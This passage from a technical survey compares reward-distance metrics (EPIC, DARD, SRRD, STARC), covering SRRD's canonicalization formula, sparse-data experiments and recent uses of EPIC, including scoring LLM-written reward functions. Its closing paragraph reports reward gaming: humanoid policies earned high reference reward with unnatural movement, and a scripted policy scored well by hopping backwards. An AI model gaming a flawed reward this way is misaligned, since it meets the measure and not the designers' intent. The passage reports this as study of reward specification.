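The objection is therefore overstated about computation but stronger about accuracy. Reacher is a simple task for robotics, yet errors in V still raised the distance between equivalent rewards from 0 to 0.90. EPIC and DARD avoid this source of error because they use averages of the reward itself.

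### SRRD, an alternative for sparse data

Nyanhongo and colleagues set out to fix a problem with those averages. When a dataset lacks some pairs of states, the sample version of EPIC still divides by the full number of pairs, so the averages are wrong and shaping no longer cancels. In an example with eight states, all the rewards are shaped versions of a constant reward, so they should have the same canonical form. They do when the sample includes every transition. But one canonical value has a standard deviation of 2.84 across random potentials when about a third of the transitions are missing, and 7.36 when 77 percent are missing.

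Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It relies mostly on transitions that follow the environment's dynamics and are therefore likely to be in the data:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S1) − R(s,A,S2) − γR(S3,A,S4) + γ²R(S1,A,S5) − γR(S2,A,S6) + γR(S3,A,S6) − γ²R(S4,A,S5)].

S1 follows s' and S2 follows s. S3 is a starting state from anywhere in the sample, and S4 follows it. S5 follows S1, and S6 follows S2. Shaping adds each potential once and subtracts it once, so they all cancel. For example, the second term in the formula adds γ²Φ(S1) and the fifth subtracts it.

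Only the last two terms can pair states that don't follow each other. If all the transitions for these terms are missing, SRRD leaves a residue of γ³Φ(S5) − γ²Φ(S6), apart from constants. In the same situation, DARD leaves γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'). SRRD's worst case is therefore smaller by a factor of γ, which is a small gain when γ is close to 1.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound for SRRD that is half of DARD's, but they measure the residue relative to the number of terms in the formula. SRRD's bound is half as large because its formula has twice as many terms.

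They tested SRRD on a 20 × 20 grid and in a bouncing-balls task. In each of 200 trials, they sampled transitions separately from a reward and from its shaped version, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD, and DARD with fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10 percent of all transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than no canonicalization.

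A distance that was always 0 would pass this test perfectly, so Nyanhongo and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether SRRD could also tell rewards apart. They guessed which agent a reward came from by using each distance to find the most similar rewards with known agents. They did this for four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases, by margins ranging from almost nothing to 13 percentage points. In a drone-combat task, it identified 78.3 percent of agents, compared with 65.1 percent for DARD and 63.7 percent for EPIC.

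These results favour SRRD over EPIC and DARD when data is sparse, but neither experiment included VAL or measured regret. SRRD leaves S'-redistribution in place, so the STARC guarantees don't apply to it. The computation it needs grows with the number of transitions times the square of the number of state-action pairs in the averages. With 1,000 of each, SRRD needs on the order of a billion operations, while EPIC needs about a million.

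### What researchers use now

EPIC remains the usual choice in applied work. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compute a STARC distance between learned rewards. The standard STARC metric appears mainly in theoretical work, such as Skalse and Abate's work on misspecification. Even theoretical work may use other measures. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) measures errors in an estimated reward by the loss from acting on it, by the difference between the policies it predicts, and by ordinary norms.

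When the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the averages in EPIC's formula reduce to a constant, so the distance is just the Pearson distance between the two raw rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this form, which needs no simulator or value function, to score predicted rewards against true ones.

EPIC's worst fault also disappears in this case, because a reward for reaching a state has no separate entries for impossible transitions. The distance can still be misleading if chance determines which of several states comes next, because large rewards in those states can dominate the correlation without affecting how policies compare.

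In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) use the same simple form to train a reward model for robots. Labels in their videos mark the current subtask, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door. They treat these labels as the true reward and train the model to minimize its EPIC distance from them. They found that this alone can cause overfitting and gives the robot no signal of progress within a subtask, where the label is constant. They therefore added a term that favours higher rewards later in a demonstration.

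Other studies use EPIC to check a finished reward model. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision-language model brought its rewards closer to the true ones in every environment tested. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards learned from demonstrations with the true rewards of simulated robots. In Reacher, the rewards learned for individual arm positions were far from the true reward, which depends on the fingertip and not on the arm's position. Taking the highest of these rewards at each step reduced the distance.

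*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) gives the most reason to doubt these distances. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises it. The study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, across four systems, ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

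On the robot-arm tasks, the written rewards had a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's rewards, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks, although it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

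We can't attribute this result to EPIC's missing guarantees alone, because a STARC distance might have done no better. Both distances ignore shaping by design, but shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from, which matters when training is short. The study also scored the robot-arm tasks by success rate rather than by return under the benchmark's reward. It compared only the best rewards from each round, which were already fairly close to the benchmark's. EPIC did separate these from random rewards, so it may still be useful for rejecting bad candidates, even if it can't rank good ones.

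A small distance is also of little use if the reference reward is flawed. In the same study, 9 of 67 policies trained on humanoid walking and crawling tasks earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. A scripted policy earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards.
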